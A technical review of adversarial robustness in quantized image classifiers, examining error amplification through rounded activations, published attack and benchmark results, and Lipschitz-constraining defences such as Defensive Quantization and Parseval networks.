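# Adversarial robustness of low-precision neural networks: error amplification, Lipschitz control and quantization-aware adversarial training

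## Quantization, adversarial examples and what "robust" means here

Quantization stores a neural network's numbers in fewer bits, so the network needs less memory and runs faster. Engineers therefore quantize networks for phones, cameras and other small devices. An image classifier has millions of weights that it learned in training, and for each image it computes intermediate values called activations. Both are normally 32-bit floating-point numbers. A quantized network replaces them with values from a small fixed set of levels: 256 levels at 8 bits per value, 16 at 4 bits, and only two in the extreme case of a binary network.

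Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network assign them to the wrong class. Quantization rounds the numbers inside a network, which changes how the network responds to small changes in its input. This could plausibly help or hurt, because a coarse quantizer might remove a small perturbation or amplify it. Published results conflict, and some of the apparent gains in robustness arose because the attacks failed for technical reasons.

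### Rounding to a few bits

Most of the work discussed here uses uniform quantization, in which the levels are evenly spaced. The quantizer needs a scale, which is the distance Δ between neighbouring levels (the quantization step), and a zero point Z, an integer offset that determines which stored integer stands for the real number zero. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, a benchmark of quantized image classifiers, use the following convention, here with the clipping written out. A real value r becomes a t-bit integer q, and q converts back into an approximation r′ of the original:

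q = clip( round(r / Δ) − Z, from −2ᵗ⁻¹ to 2ᵗ⁻¹ − 1 )

r′ = Δ · (q + Z)

Clipping moves any integer outside the permitted range to the nearer end of it.

A 3-bit quantizer for activations between 0 and 6 has eight levels with seven gaps between them, so Δ = 6/7 ≈ 0.857. The integers run from −4 to 3, and Z = 4. An activation of 2.0 is 2.33 steps above zero, which rounds to 2; the network stores −2 and reads it back as 1.714. An activation of 2.1 also comes back as 1.714, but 2.2 is 2.57 steps above zero, which rounds to 3 and comes back as 2.571. Anything above 6 comes back as 6.

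Inside the range, the rounding error never exceeds half a step, about 0.43. But rounding can erase or amplify the difference between two activations. Raising an activation from 2.0 to 2.1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising it from 2.1 to 2.2 moves the output by a whole step, more than eight times the change in the input. Over the same range, the step shrinks to 0.4 at 4 bits and about 0.024 at 8 bits.

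The effect of quantization depends on whether a method rounds the weights, the activations or both. Weights are fixed after training, so rounding them gives a slightly different network whose output still varies continuously with the image. Activations depend on the image, so rounding them makes the output a step function, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps. W4A4 means 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, though some papers write A4W4.

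Post-training quantization rounds a finished network, at most using some data to choose the ranges. It is quick, but Xiao and colleagues note that it often reduces accuracy. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding in the forward pass during training or later fine-tuning, so that the weights adapt to it.

Quantization-aware training needs gradients to pass through the rounding function. But that function's gradient is zero between its jumps and undefined at them, so no learning signal would get through. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds as normal in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity, with derivative 1, in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is technically wrong but close enough to be useful.

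The quantizers that recur in the experiments differ mainly in how they set their range. DoReFa clips activations to [0, 1] and then rounds them. PACT learns the upper clipping threshold during training. LSQ learns the step size together with the weights.

### Attacks, and training against them

For an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, an adversarial example is an image x′ within distance ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ y. Most of this literature uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the perturbation budget ε limits how much each pixel can change. On the 0 to 255 scale, the usual budget is 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 4 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Papers that rescale pixels to lie between 0 and 1 write the budget of 8 as 8/255, or about 0.031.

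The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, and shifts every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, brings the image back within the budget. Both are white-box attacks, meaning they use the target network's own gradients.

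The standard tool for measuring robustness is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximise different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two classes. These three attacks need gradients, while Square needs only the network's output. It alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and found that earlier evaluations had overstated robustness, often by more than ten percentage points.

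A measured robust accuracy is thus an upper estimate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, since one working attack is enough to break a defence. They measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the defence of Madry and colleagues, which they considered sound. The same defence now scores 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that evaluates defences with AutoAttack.

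An attacker without access to the target network can craft adversarial examples on another network and use them against the target. These transfer attacks are sometimes stronger than white-box attacks, even though they use less information about the target. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a network with a differential-equation block built on top of an existing robust model, has 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone. Adding attacks crafted on the underlying model lowers this to 64.20%. The likely explanation is gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

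Athalye and colleagues also introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a general method for attacking networks that contain layers with unusable gradients. BPDA runs the real network on the forward pass and replaces each such layer with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The straight-through estimator, which engineers use to train quantized networks, is the special case in which the approximation is the identity function, so attackers can use it too. Without a substitute of this kind, three of AutoAttack's four components have no usable gradients in a network with rounded activations.

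The main defence is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues formulated as a min-max problem. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so in practice PGD approximates it. At each training step, PGD perturbs a batch of images against the current weights, and the optimiser then updates the weights on the perturbed batch.

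This lowers accuracy on unmodified images even before any rounding. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at ε = 4.

### Three properties under one name

"Robust quantization" can refer to at least three different things. Here it means resistance to adversarial inputs, where the network is quantized and its stored weights are intact, but someone has tampered with the image.

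Other papers call a network robust if it tolerates the rounding itself, meaning that it classifies ordinary images about as well after quantization as before, or that it keeps working when the bit width changes. This implies little about how the network handles attacks. A conventionally trained network can lose almost no accuracy when rounded to 8 bits and still fail on every adversarial example.

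Other papers deal with hardware faults. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) studied chips that save energy by running their memory at low voltage. As the voltage falls, the rate of bit flips rises exponentially, and the flips corrupt the quantized weights. An attacker can also lower the voltage deliberately or flip chosen bits. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, but flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, which left the images unaltered, 320 maliciously chosen flips raised the test error of a network with no special training above 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Training on such errors reduced it to 26.22%.

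Images can be altered without an adversary. Xiao and colleagues also tested quantized ImageNet classifiers on natural corruptions such as snow and motion blur, and on the small discrepancies between images decoded or resized by different software. Reducing the bit width generally raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on corrupted images. A claim that low precision "improves robustness" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of robustness the author measured.

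### How robust a full-precision network can be

Judging a quantized network requires knowing what an unquantized one achieves. The figures below are from RobustBench, except the ImageNet figure, which is from Bunzel's review of the same leaderboard.

| Dataset and budget | Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
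| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | PreActResNet-18, 100 million synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | ResNet-18, no extra data | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | WideResNet-34-10, Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, for a very large network. Bunzel gives a higher record, 75.28%, because that review ranks models by AutoAttack alone. The higher figure belongs to a network with MeanSparse, an operator added after adversarial training that suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. When RobustBench also attacked this network with BPDA, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the operator. A second CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse fell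 from 72.08% to 68.94%, against 71.07% for its base model. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, RobustBench records a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again slightly below the base model. These results are relevant to quantization because flattening small variations is also roughly what a quantizer does within a step.

It is also a reason to be wary of the 62.12% on ImageNet, which comes from the same operator without that correction. Work on scale provides stronger evidence of progress on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large vision transformer on a web-scale image collection and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. Added to the 59.56% that led at ε = 4, that gives about 71%. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% under AutoAttack.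 If they used the customary budget of 4, the current ImageNet record is a little over 71%.

Small networks are the fairer comparison for many quantized models, and their robust accuracy is much lower. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which concerns low-compute forms of adversarial training, reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs. Together with the table, this suggests that a network of this size reaches 50 to 52% without extra data, and about six points more with a large supply of synthetic images. A result of 65% for a quantized ResNet-18 at ε = 8 would therefore be suspect.

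The natural ceiling for robust accuracy is below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the 73.71% network, fitted scaling laws that predict a plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10. In a small trial, they showed people the images that had fooled their network and estimated that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some perturbed images no longer match their original label.

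The leaderboard figures may be somewhat too high. Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, suspect that synthetic training images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate scores. The problem is more serious for anyone who relies on AutoAttack alone. Boytsov (2025) describes randomized ensembles that have near-record AutoAttack accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and ImageNet, but almost no accuracy against attacks designed for them.

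RobustBench has no direct standard for low-precision networks. The two CIFAR-10 entries it marks as compressed are pruned networks, which have had weights removed rather than rounded. A quantized model's robust accuracy has to be compared with that of a full-precision network with the same architecture and training data, under the same attack, and not every paper includes this comparison.

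## How rounding inside a network can enlarge a perturbation

A program can round the colours of an image before classifying it. At 4 bits per colour channel, neighbouring levels are 17 units apart on the 0 to 255 scale, so a perturbation of a few units should disappear. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested this in *Feature Squeezing* on images altered by an attacker who didn't know about the rounding. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reducing every pixel to black or white raised accuracy under FGSM from 54% to 92%. On CIFAR-10, 4-bit colour raised accuracy from zero to about 70% against an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two percentage points.

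Rounding the activations of hidden layers seems to make networks easier to fool. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found this effect even at bit widths that left clean accuracy intact. They argued that a perturbation grows as it passes through the network, until it is so large that rounding enlarges it instead of removing it. Later work often repeats this explanation. For example, *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) applies it to quantized language models on small devices, without measuring the effect.

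Colour rounding is much weaker as a defence against an attacker who allows for it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on every MNIST image tried at 1 bit per pixel, although the average Euclidean size of the perturbation had to rise from 1.38 to 3.86. Xu and colleagues themselves noted that rounding can magnify a tiny change. For example, an attacker can make an image that looks uniformly grey by setting every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding to one bit then turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

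### Error amplification in an unquantized network

The idea that perturbations grow from layer to layer came from work on denoising adversarial images, not from work on quantization. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to restore each adversarial image to its original, pixel by pixel, before classification. At ε = 16 on ImageNet, the network cut the average pixel difference from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy under white-box attack barely changed, from 14.4% to 13.8%.

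To find out why, they compared the classifier's activations on clean and altered images, layer by layer. Writing f_l(x) for the activations of layer l on image x, they computed

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

which is the total absolute difference as a fraction of the total activation. They averaged this over 30 images. The little that the denoiser had left behind grew through the layers, and near the output it was almost as large as the difference for untreated adversarial images. Gaussian noise ended up far smaller. Liao and colleagues called this growth the error amplification effect. When they retrained the denoiser to match the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels, accuracy at ε = 16 rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images now contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones.

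The classifier ran at full precision, so rounding did not cause the perturbation to grow. The growth also depended heavily on the perturbation's direction, since one chosen by an attacker grows much more than a random one.

### The experiments behind the claim

Lin and colleagues measured the same kind of ratio with Euclidean distances. For clean activations A and perturbed activations A_adv, their normalized distance is

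D(A, A_adv) = ‖A − A_adv‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 test images with budgets ε from 1 to 8 and recorded the activations after the first convolutional layer. (The network was a Wide ResNet according to the paper's text, but VGG-16 according to the figure's caption.) They then computed the distance D on both the raw activations and the activations rounded to 3 bits. Rounding reduced D at small budgets and increased it above about ε = 3.

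In a second experiment, they measured D at the input of every convolutional layer of a quantized VGG-16. It increased with depth, and increased more at lower bit widths. Their explanation is that a perturbation of 8 units out of 255 is small enough in the image for rounding to reduce it, but amplification through the layers makes it large enough for rounding to enlarge it. In their first experiment, a budget of 8 was already well past this crossover after a single layer, so this does not take much depth.

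The accuracy figures below are for the Wide ResNet. Lin and colleagues trained each network in the ordinary way, with activations rounded to the stated bit width during training, and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 8.

| Activation bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |
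| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% |

At 5 bits, clean accuracy is essentially unchanged, but the paper reports that accuracy under attack is 9.2 points lower than at full precision. In VGG-16, the gap is 25.3 points. Gradient masking is an unlikely cause, since attacks crafted on a separately trained VGG-16 produced the same trend.

But FGSM is a weak attack. Under PGD at the same budget, even the full-precision Wide ResNet keeps only about 1% accuracy. The table therefore shows how easily a one-step attack succeeds against networks that have almost no robustness. Each row is also a separate training run, so some of the gap may come from differences in the learned weights rather than from rounding.

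Results differ across other experiments. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023), ResNet-18 networks with fewer bits mostly withstood small perturbations better than the full-precision network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), which concerns rounded weights, reports a crossover in the opposite direction, where more precision helps against weak attacks but hurts against strong ones.

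### What the arithmetic guarantees

Part of the mechanism follows from the definition of rounding. Let Q be a uniform quantizer with step Δ, and let a and b be two values within its range. Rounding moves each of them by at most Δ/2, so the gap between them can widen by at most one step:

|Q(a) − Q(b)| ≤ |a − b| + Δ

For a layer with d activations, the Euclidean distance can grow by at most √d · Δ. Now suppose that each layer, before its rounding, can stretch distances by a factor of at most k, which is its Lipschitz constant. If e_l is the distance between the clean and perturbed activations after layer l, then

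e_l ≤ k · e_(l−1) + √d · Δ

Applying this L times, with the same k, d and Δ throughout, gives

e_L ≤ kᴸ · e_0 + √d · Δ · (kᴸ − 1)/(k − 1)

The first term comes from the original perturbation, and the second is the most that rounding could add across the layers. With k = 1.2 and 20 layers, k²⁰ is about 38, so the original perturbation can grow 38-fold, and the rounding terms can add as much as 187 times √d · Δ. With k = 0.9, the original perturbation shrinks to about an eighth of its size, and the rounding terms stay below nine times √d · Δ. Because of this sensitivity to k, Lin and colleagues built a regularizer that holds k near 1.

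The bound is very loose. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 activations has d = 65,536, so √d is 256. With 3-bit activations between 0 and 6, Δ = 0.857, and the bound allows one rounding to add 219 to the distance. If the activations have a root-mean-square value of 1, the whole vector has length 256, so after a single layer the bound already permits a difference almost as large as the activations. It does so even when the two images are identical, although identical inputs always round to identical outputs. The recurrence can therefore show that a network is safe when k and Δ are small enough, but not that rounding does any damage.

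An absolute growth factor of 1.2 also does not imply that D rises. D is the size of the difference between the clean and perturbed activations divided by the size of the activations, so it rises only if the layer stretches the attacker's perturbation more than it stretches the image's own activations.

Similar recurrences describe a different error, the gap between a quantized network's output and that of its full-precision original on the same image. *Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks Through the Lens of Partial Differential Equations* (2021) treats activation rounding as noise that enters at every layer, and argues that this noise could do as much harm as an attack even though no attacker chose it. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) extends the term "error amplification" to the error from rounding weights. Both errors are present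 on clean images too. A quantized network can have a large error of this kind and still respond to an attacker's perturbation much as its full-precision original does.

### When rounding removes a perturbation

Lin and colleagues base their argument on the premise that rounding removes small perturbations, but whether it does depends on where the activations lie relative to the rounding thresholds.

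Take an activation that is equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, and shift it by δ, where δ is less than Δ. With probability δ/Δ the shift crosses a rounding threshold and the output jumps by a whole step; otherwise the shift vanishes. The average absolute change is then (δ/Δ) · Δ = δ, exactly what it was without rounding. The average squared change is (δ/Δ) · Δ² = δΔ, so the root-mean-square change is

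√(δΔ)

which is always larger than δ. With δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.857 it is 0.29, nearly three times the original shift. A shift of 0.01 grows about ninefold. For shifts larger than a step the relative increase fades, but it never turns into a decrease. Rounding evenly spread activations does not reduce Euclidean distance at any perturbation size, and small perturbations grow the most in relative terms.

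The calculation is a one-dimensional analogue of Buffon's needle, the eighteenth-century problem of how often a needle dropped on a striped floor crosses a line. Jacques (2013), in *A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma*, used that problem to analyse how random projection followed by uniform rounding changes the distances between points. The distortion is mainly additive when the quantizer is coarse, while a fine quantizer almost preserves the distances.

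This is the reverse of the curve that Lin and colleagues measured, in which small perturbations shrank. Their result therefore requires activations that sit away from the thresholds. A ReLU produces many of these because it sets every negative value to zero. With a step of 0.857, the first threshold is at about 0.43. An activation at zero that shifts by 0.1, or even 0.4, rounds back to zero, which removes the perturbation. If it shifts by 0.45, it rounds to 0.857, which almost doubles the perturbation. A layer with enough activations near zero would show the measured pattern, with rounding helping up to some perturbation size and hurting beyond it.

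Rounding reduces the overall Euclidean distance only if a large share of the activations start at zero. If the rest are evenly spread and every activation shifts by 0.1, that share must exceed 88%. For a shift of 0.3, it must exceed 65%. Real perturbations shift different activations by different amounts, so these percentages are only a guide, but they suggest that the crossover near ε = 3 is specific to one layer, one network and one step size.

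The same reasoning changes the interpretation of the colour-depth results. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, far from the threshold at mid-grey, and the FGSM examples of Xu and colleagues moved them by about 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. Rounding to one bit erases a perturbation like that. In photographs, pixel values fall anywhere between the levels. The FGSM perturbations on CIFAR-10 were about 4 units in size, and with levels 17 units apart, the formula gives a root-mean-square difference of about 8 after rounding, twice the original size. Accuracy under FGSM accordingly rose only from 15% to 21%. The much larger gain against the smallest-perturbation attack probably has another cause, which is that such an attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, so almost any disturbance can push the image back. The contrast between rounding images, which supposedly helps,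 and rounding hidden layers, which supposedly hurts, is therefore due in large part to the peculiarities of MNIST and of one type of attack.

A larger Euclidean distance may not make an attack more successful, because the next layer computes weighted sums of the activations, and rounding affects a sum differently. Suppose that an attacker shifts 1,000 evenly spread activations by 0.1 each in the same direction, and that the next layer adds them with weight 1. Without rounding, the sum changes by 100. With a rounding step of 0.857, about 117 of the activations jump by a full step and the rest do not change. The sum still changes by 100 on average, give or take about 9. Rounding has nearly tripled the Euclidean distance but left the perturbation's effect on the sum, which the attack relies on, almost unchanged.

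The extra distance is scatter, which depends on where each activation lay between its levels. If it behaves like random noise, the measurements of Liao and colleagues suggest that later layers will amplify it comparatively little. An attacker who computes gradients through the rounding with a straight-through estimator may be able to steer some of the jumps, so the scatter could still do harm, but D probably overstates the damage. The extra distance also depends on the norm. With the absolute differences that Liao and colleagues used, rounding evenly spread activations would leave the distance unchanged on average.

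### Which layers matter most

If every layer stretches distances, rounding errors from early layers can grow the most. In the example with k = 1.2 and 20 layers, a rounding error from the first layer can grow 32-fold by the end, while one from the last layer does not grow. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, also single out the early layers, on other grounds. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a range of budgets up to ε = 12, then rounded the activations after one block at a time.

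They used two attacks suited to a network with rounding in it. One crafts PGD examples on the unrounded network and transfers them. The other is BPDA with a straight-through estimator. These are the robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 that they trained and attacked at ε = 8:

| Rounding applied after | Transfer attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 48.77% | 48.77% |
| First convolution | 51.00% | 48.74% |
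| Block 1 | 49.36% | 49.28% |
| Block 2 | 49.43% | 49.33% |
| Block 3 | 49.56% | 49.58% |
| Block 4 | 48.84% | 49.56% |

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that robustness is highly sensitive to precision after the first and second layers, and that rounding there improves it. But the 2.2-point gain from rounding after the first convolution disappears under BPDA. Counting only the stronger attack in each row, rounding at any one position changes robust accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Rounding after the first convolution has a larger effect at other training budgets, but the direction varies. Under BPDA at ε = 8, it adds 1.4 points for the network trained at ε = 2 and subtracts 1.4 points for the one trained at ε = 12.

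None of this resembles the losses of 9 and 25 points that Lin and colleagues found. Rounding one block is milder than rounding them all, but adversarial training probably accounts for much of the difference. An appendix to *Defensive Quantization* includes an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 2-bit activations throughout. For activations between 0 and 6, the rounding step is 2, more than twice the 3-bit step. Compared with full precision, accuracy under white-box PGD fell from 50.51% to 48.90%, while clean accuracy fell more, from 83.47% to 78.97%. If rounding strongly enlarged adversarial perturbations in that network, accuracy under attack should have fallen more than clean accuracy did.

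Sridhar and colleagues also argue that the first two layers are mainly responsible for amplifying perturbations, because the filters there have much larger maximum weights than filters elsewhere. They take a filter's maximum weight as its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ distance. But the correct constant is the sum of the absolute weights, because changing every input by up to ε can change the output by up to ε times that sum. A standard ResNet-18 filter has 27 weights in the first layer (nine positions in three colour channels) and 576 in the next, and many small weights can easily add up to more than a few large ones. The larger maximum weights in the early filters therefore don't establish where the amplification occurs.

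In *QUANOS*, Panda (2020) measured activations directly, using the same normalized distance as Lin and colleagues. In a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, the distance was highest in layers 4 to 10, with peaks at layers 5 and 7, and low at layers 15 and 17. Lin and colleagues saw the distance grow with depth in the closely related VGG-16, so this growth is not a general rule even within one family of networks.

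Panda also drew the opposite practical conclusion, giving the fewest bits to the layers with the largest distances. Starting from 16 bits, a layer with a distance of 0.9 drops to 2 bits, and one with a distance of 0.4 drops to 10. Under the amplification account, coarse rounding should do the most harm in the layers with the largest distances. Yet Panda reports robust accuracy 3 to 4 points higher than that of a uniform 8-bit network. The scheme is intended to disrupt adversarial gradients, and Panda evaluated it with gradient-based white-box attacks, FGSM and a seven-step PGD. Gradient masking could therefore explain the improvement, so the result is weak evidence against Lin and colleagues.

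The most detailed recent measurements concern random errors. In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) split the error at each layer of a 6-bit network into a part inherited from earlier layers and a part added by the layer's own rounding. In plain fully connected networks, each layer multiplied the inherited error by 1.01 to 1.05, which compounds to a factor of 1.2 to 2.7 over 20 layers, far below 38. After training with noise or rounding, the factor per layer dropped to between 0.96 and 0.98, so inherited errors shrank.

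Tarawneh also injected small random noise at every weight matrix and activation, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. In standard convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, this sensitivity stayed level or fell slightly as the networks got deeper. It rose mainly in networks that Tarawneh had designed to be difficult, such as residual networks without normalization or branch scaling. In *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix*, Pang and Cai (2025) added Gaussian noise to the input of a ResNet-18 and found that its output became less stable as training went on, in both the full-precision and quantized versions.

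The total error also depends on how individual errors combine. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* describes the perturbation and the rounding error as reinforcing each other at every layer. In Tarawneh's fully connected networks, new and inherited rounding errors neither reinforced nor cancelled each other on average, and in the convolutional networks they reinforced each other only slightly. Independent errors like these accumulate slowly. If 20 layers each add an error of the same size and no layer amplifies it, the total is about 4.5 times a single error, compared with 20 times under the worst-case bound.

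Tarawneh left the input images unperturbed, so these factors describe the growth of non-adversarial errors. An attacker looks for the perturbations that the network amplifies most, and Liao and colleagues found that such perturbations grew far more than Gaussian noise did in the same classifier. A factor of 1.01 to 1.05 per layer is therefore probably an underestimate for adversarial inputs.

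## Controlling the Lipschitz constant during quantization

If rounding does harm because perturbations grow as they pass through a network, one remedy is to stop that growth. Lin and colleagues based their method, Defensive Quantization, on this idea. It rounds activations during training in the usual way and adds a penalty to the loss that discourages each layer from amplifying differences between its inputs. They also argued that if the network keeps perturbations small, rounding should remove them, which would make the quantized network more robust than its full-precision counterpart.

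### From the product bound to a loss function

A network is a chain of layers φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_L, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its layers:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φ_L)

Here f computes a score, or logit, for each class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, points out that the final choice of class cannot be Lipschitz because it jumps from one value to another.

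If every factor is at most 1, the product is too, and the logits of two images cannot be further apart than the images themselves. Lin and colleagues call such a network non-expansive. A small perturbation of the image stays small at every layer. The argument is that rounding then removes it, so the attack fails.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of W. If the rows of W are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, all the singular values are 1, and so is the spectral norm. Lin and colleagues therefore penalise departures from this condition:

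L = L_CE + (β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, the sum runs over all weight matrices, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the squared norm is the sum of squared entries, the penalty for one layer equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over its singular values σ, plus a constant. The constant appears because WᵀW often cannot equal the identity. For example, if W has 64 rows and 576 columns, WᵀW is a 576 × 576 matrix of rank at most 64, so the penalty is at least 512. The constant has zero gradient, so it does not affect training.

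The penalty pulls large singular values down to 1, but it also pushes small ones up, which a non-expansive layer does not need. Two older methods act only on the largest singular value. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), Yoshida and Miyato add the square of this value to the loss, while the spectral normalization of Miyato and colleagues divides the matrix by it. Lin and colleagues justify their choice by the amount of computation needed to find singular values during training. But power iteration can estimate the largest one with little computation, by multiplying a vector by W and Wᵀ in turn. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019), a paper on the spectral norms of convolutions, reports that the existing methods needed only one such iteration per training step, with negligible overhead.

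The penalty comes from *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), which had nothing to do with quantization. Cisse and colleagues kept it out of the loss. After each ordinary training step, they moved the weights slightly towards orthogonality:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This update changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which moves it toward 1. With β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, each correction is tiny, but there are many of them. In the fully connected networks, the singular values ended up tightly concentrated around 1.

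Convolutions and residual connections need separate treatment. A convolution's weights form a four-dimensional array (output channels, input channels, height and width), which both papers flatten into a matrix with one row per output channel. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels gives the 64 × 576 matrix above.

A residual block adds its input x to the output F(x) of a few layers. If both terms can move by a distance t, their sum can move by 2t. The Wide ResNet that Lin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has 12 such blocks, so the sums alone could contribute a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. Both papers replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)F(x), with α learned during training and kept between 0 and 1 by a projection. The average cannot move further than whichever term moves more.

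### Layers that still stretch

The product bound holds for any chain of Lipschitz functions, but it is very loose. Singla and Feizi list the exact spectral norms of 17 convolutions in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The norms range from 3.82 to 17.60, and their product is about 2 × 10¹⁴, not counting normalization layers and residual connections. A perturbation would grow by this factor only if it came out of each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the bound can be arbitrarily loose compared with the local Lipschitz constant around a given image.

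The argument holds even though the bound is loose, because the Lipschitz constant is still at most 1. But a network whose layers all satisfy the constraint probably shrinks most distances much more than necessary, including those between images of different classes.

Convolutions are a more serious problem, because the flattened matrix can have spectral norm 1 while the layer stretches distances threefold. For example, suppose a layer has one input channel, one output channel and a 3×3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3. The flattened filter is a single row of length √(9 · 1/9) = 1, so the penalty is at its minimum. But raising every pixel by 0.1 raises each output away from the borders by 9 · 1/3 · 0.1 = 0.3.

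Singla and Feizi proved that the true norm of an h × w convolution is at most √(hw) times the norm of the flattened matrix, or three times for a 3×3 filter. Their ResNet-18 figures imply that the true norm was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the flattened one in the 3×3 layers, so the gap is not confined to contrived filters. In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that orthogonality of the flattened matrix is necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution, and proposed a penalty on the convolution itself.

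Cisse and colleagues had accounted for this problem by dividing the output of a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1 by √(2k + 1), since the convolution uses each input value up to 2k + 1 times. The equivalent for a 3×3 filter is to divide by 3. Lin and colleagues adopted the flattening but do not mention dividing the output.

Without it, two consecutive convolutions inside a residual block can stretch distances ninefold even if the penalty is at its minimum. Averaging their output equally with the block's input gives a Lipschitz bound of 5 for the block and 5¹², or about 244 million, for 12 blocks. The real network surely amplifies far less, but the theory no longer guarantees that it is non-expansive.

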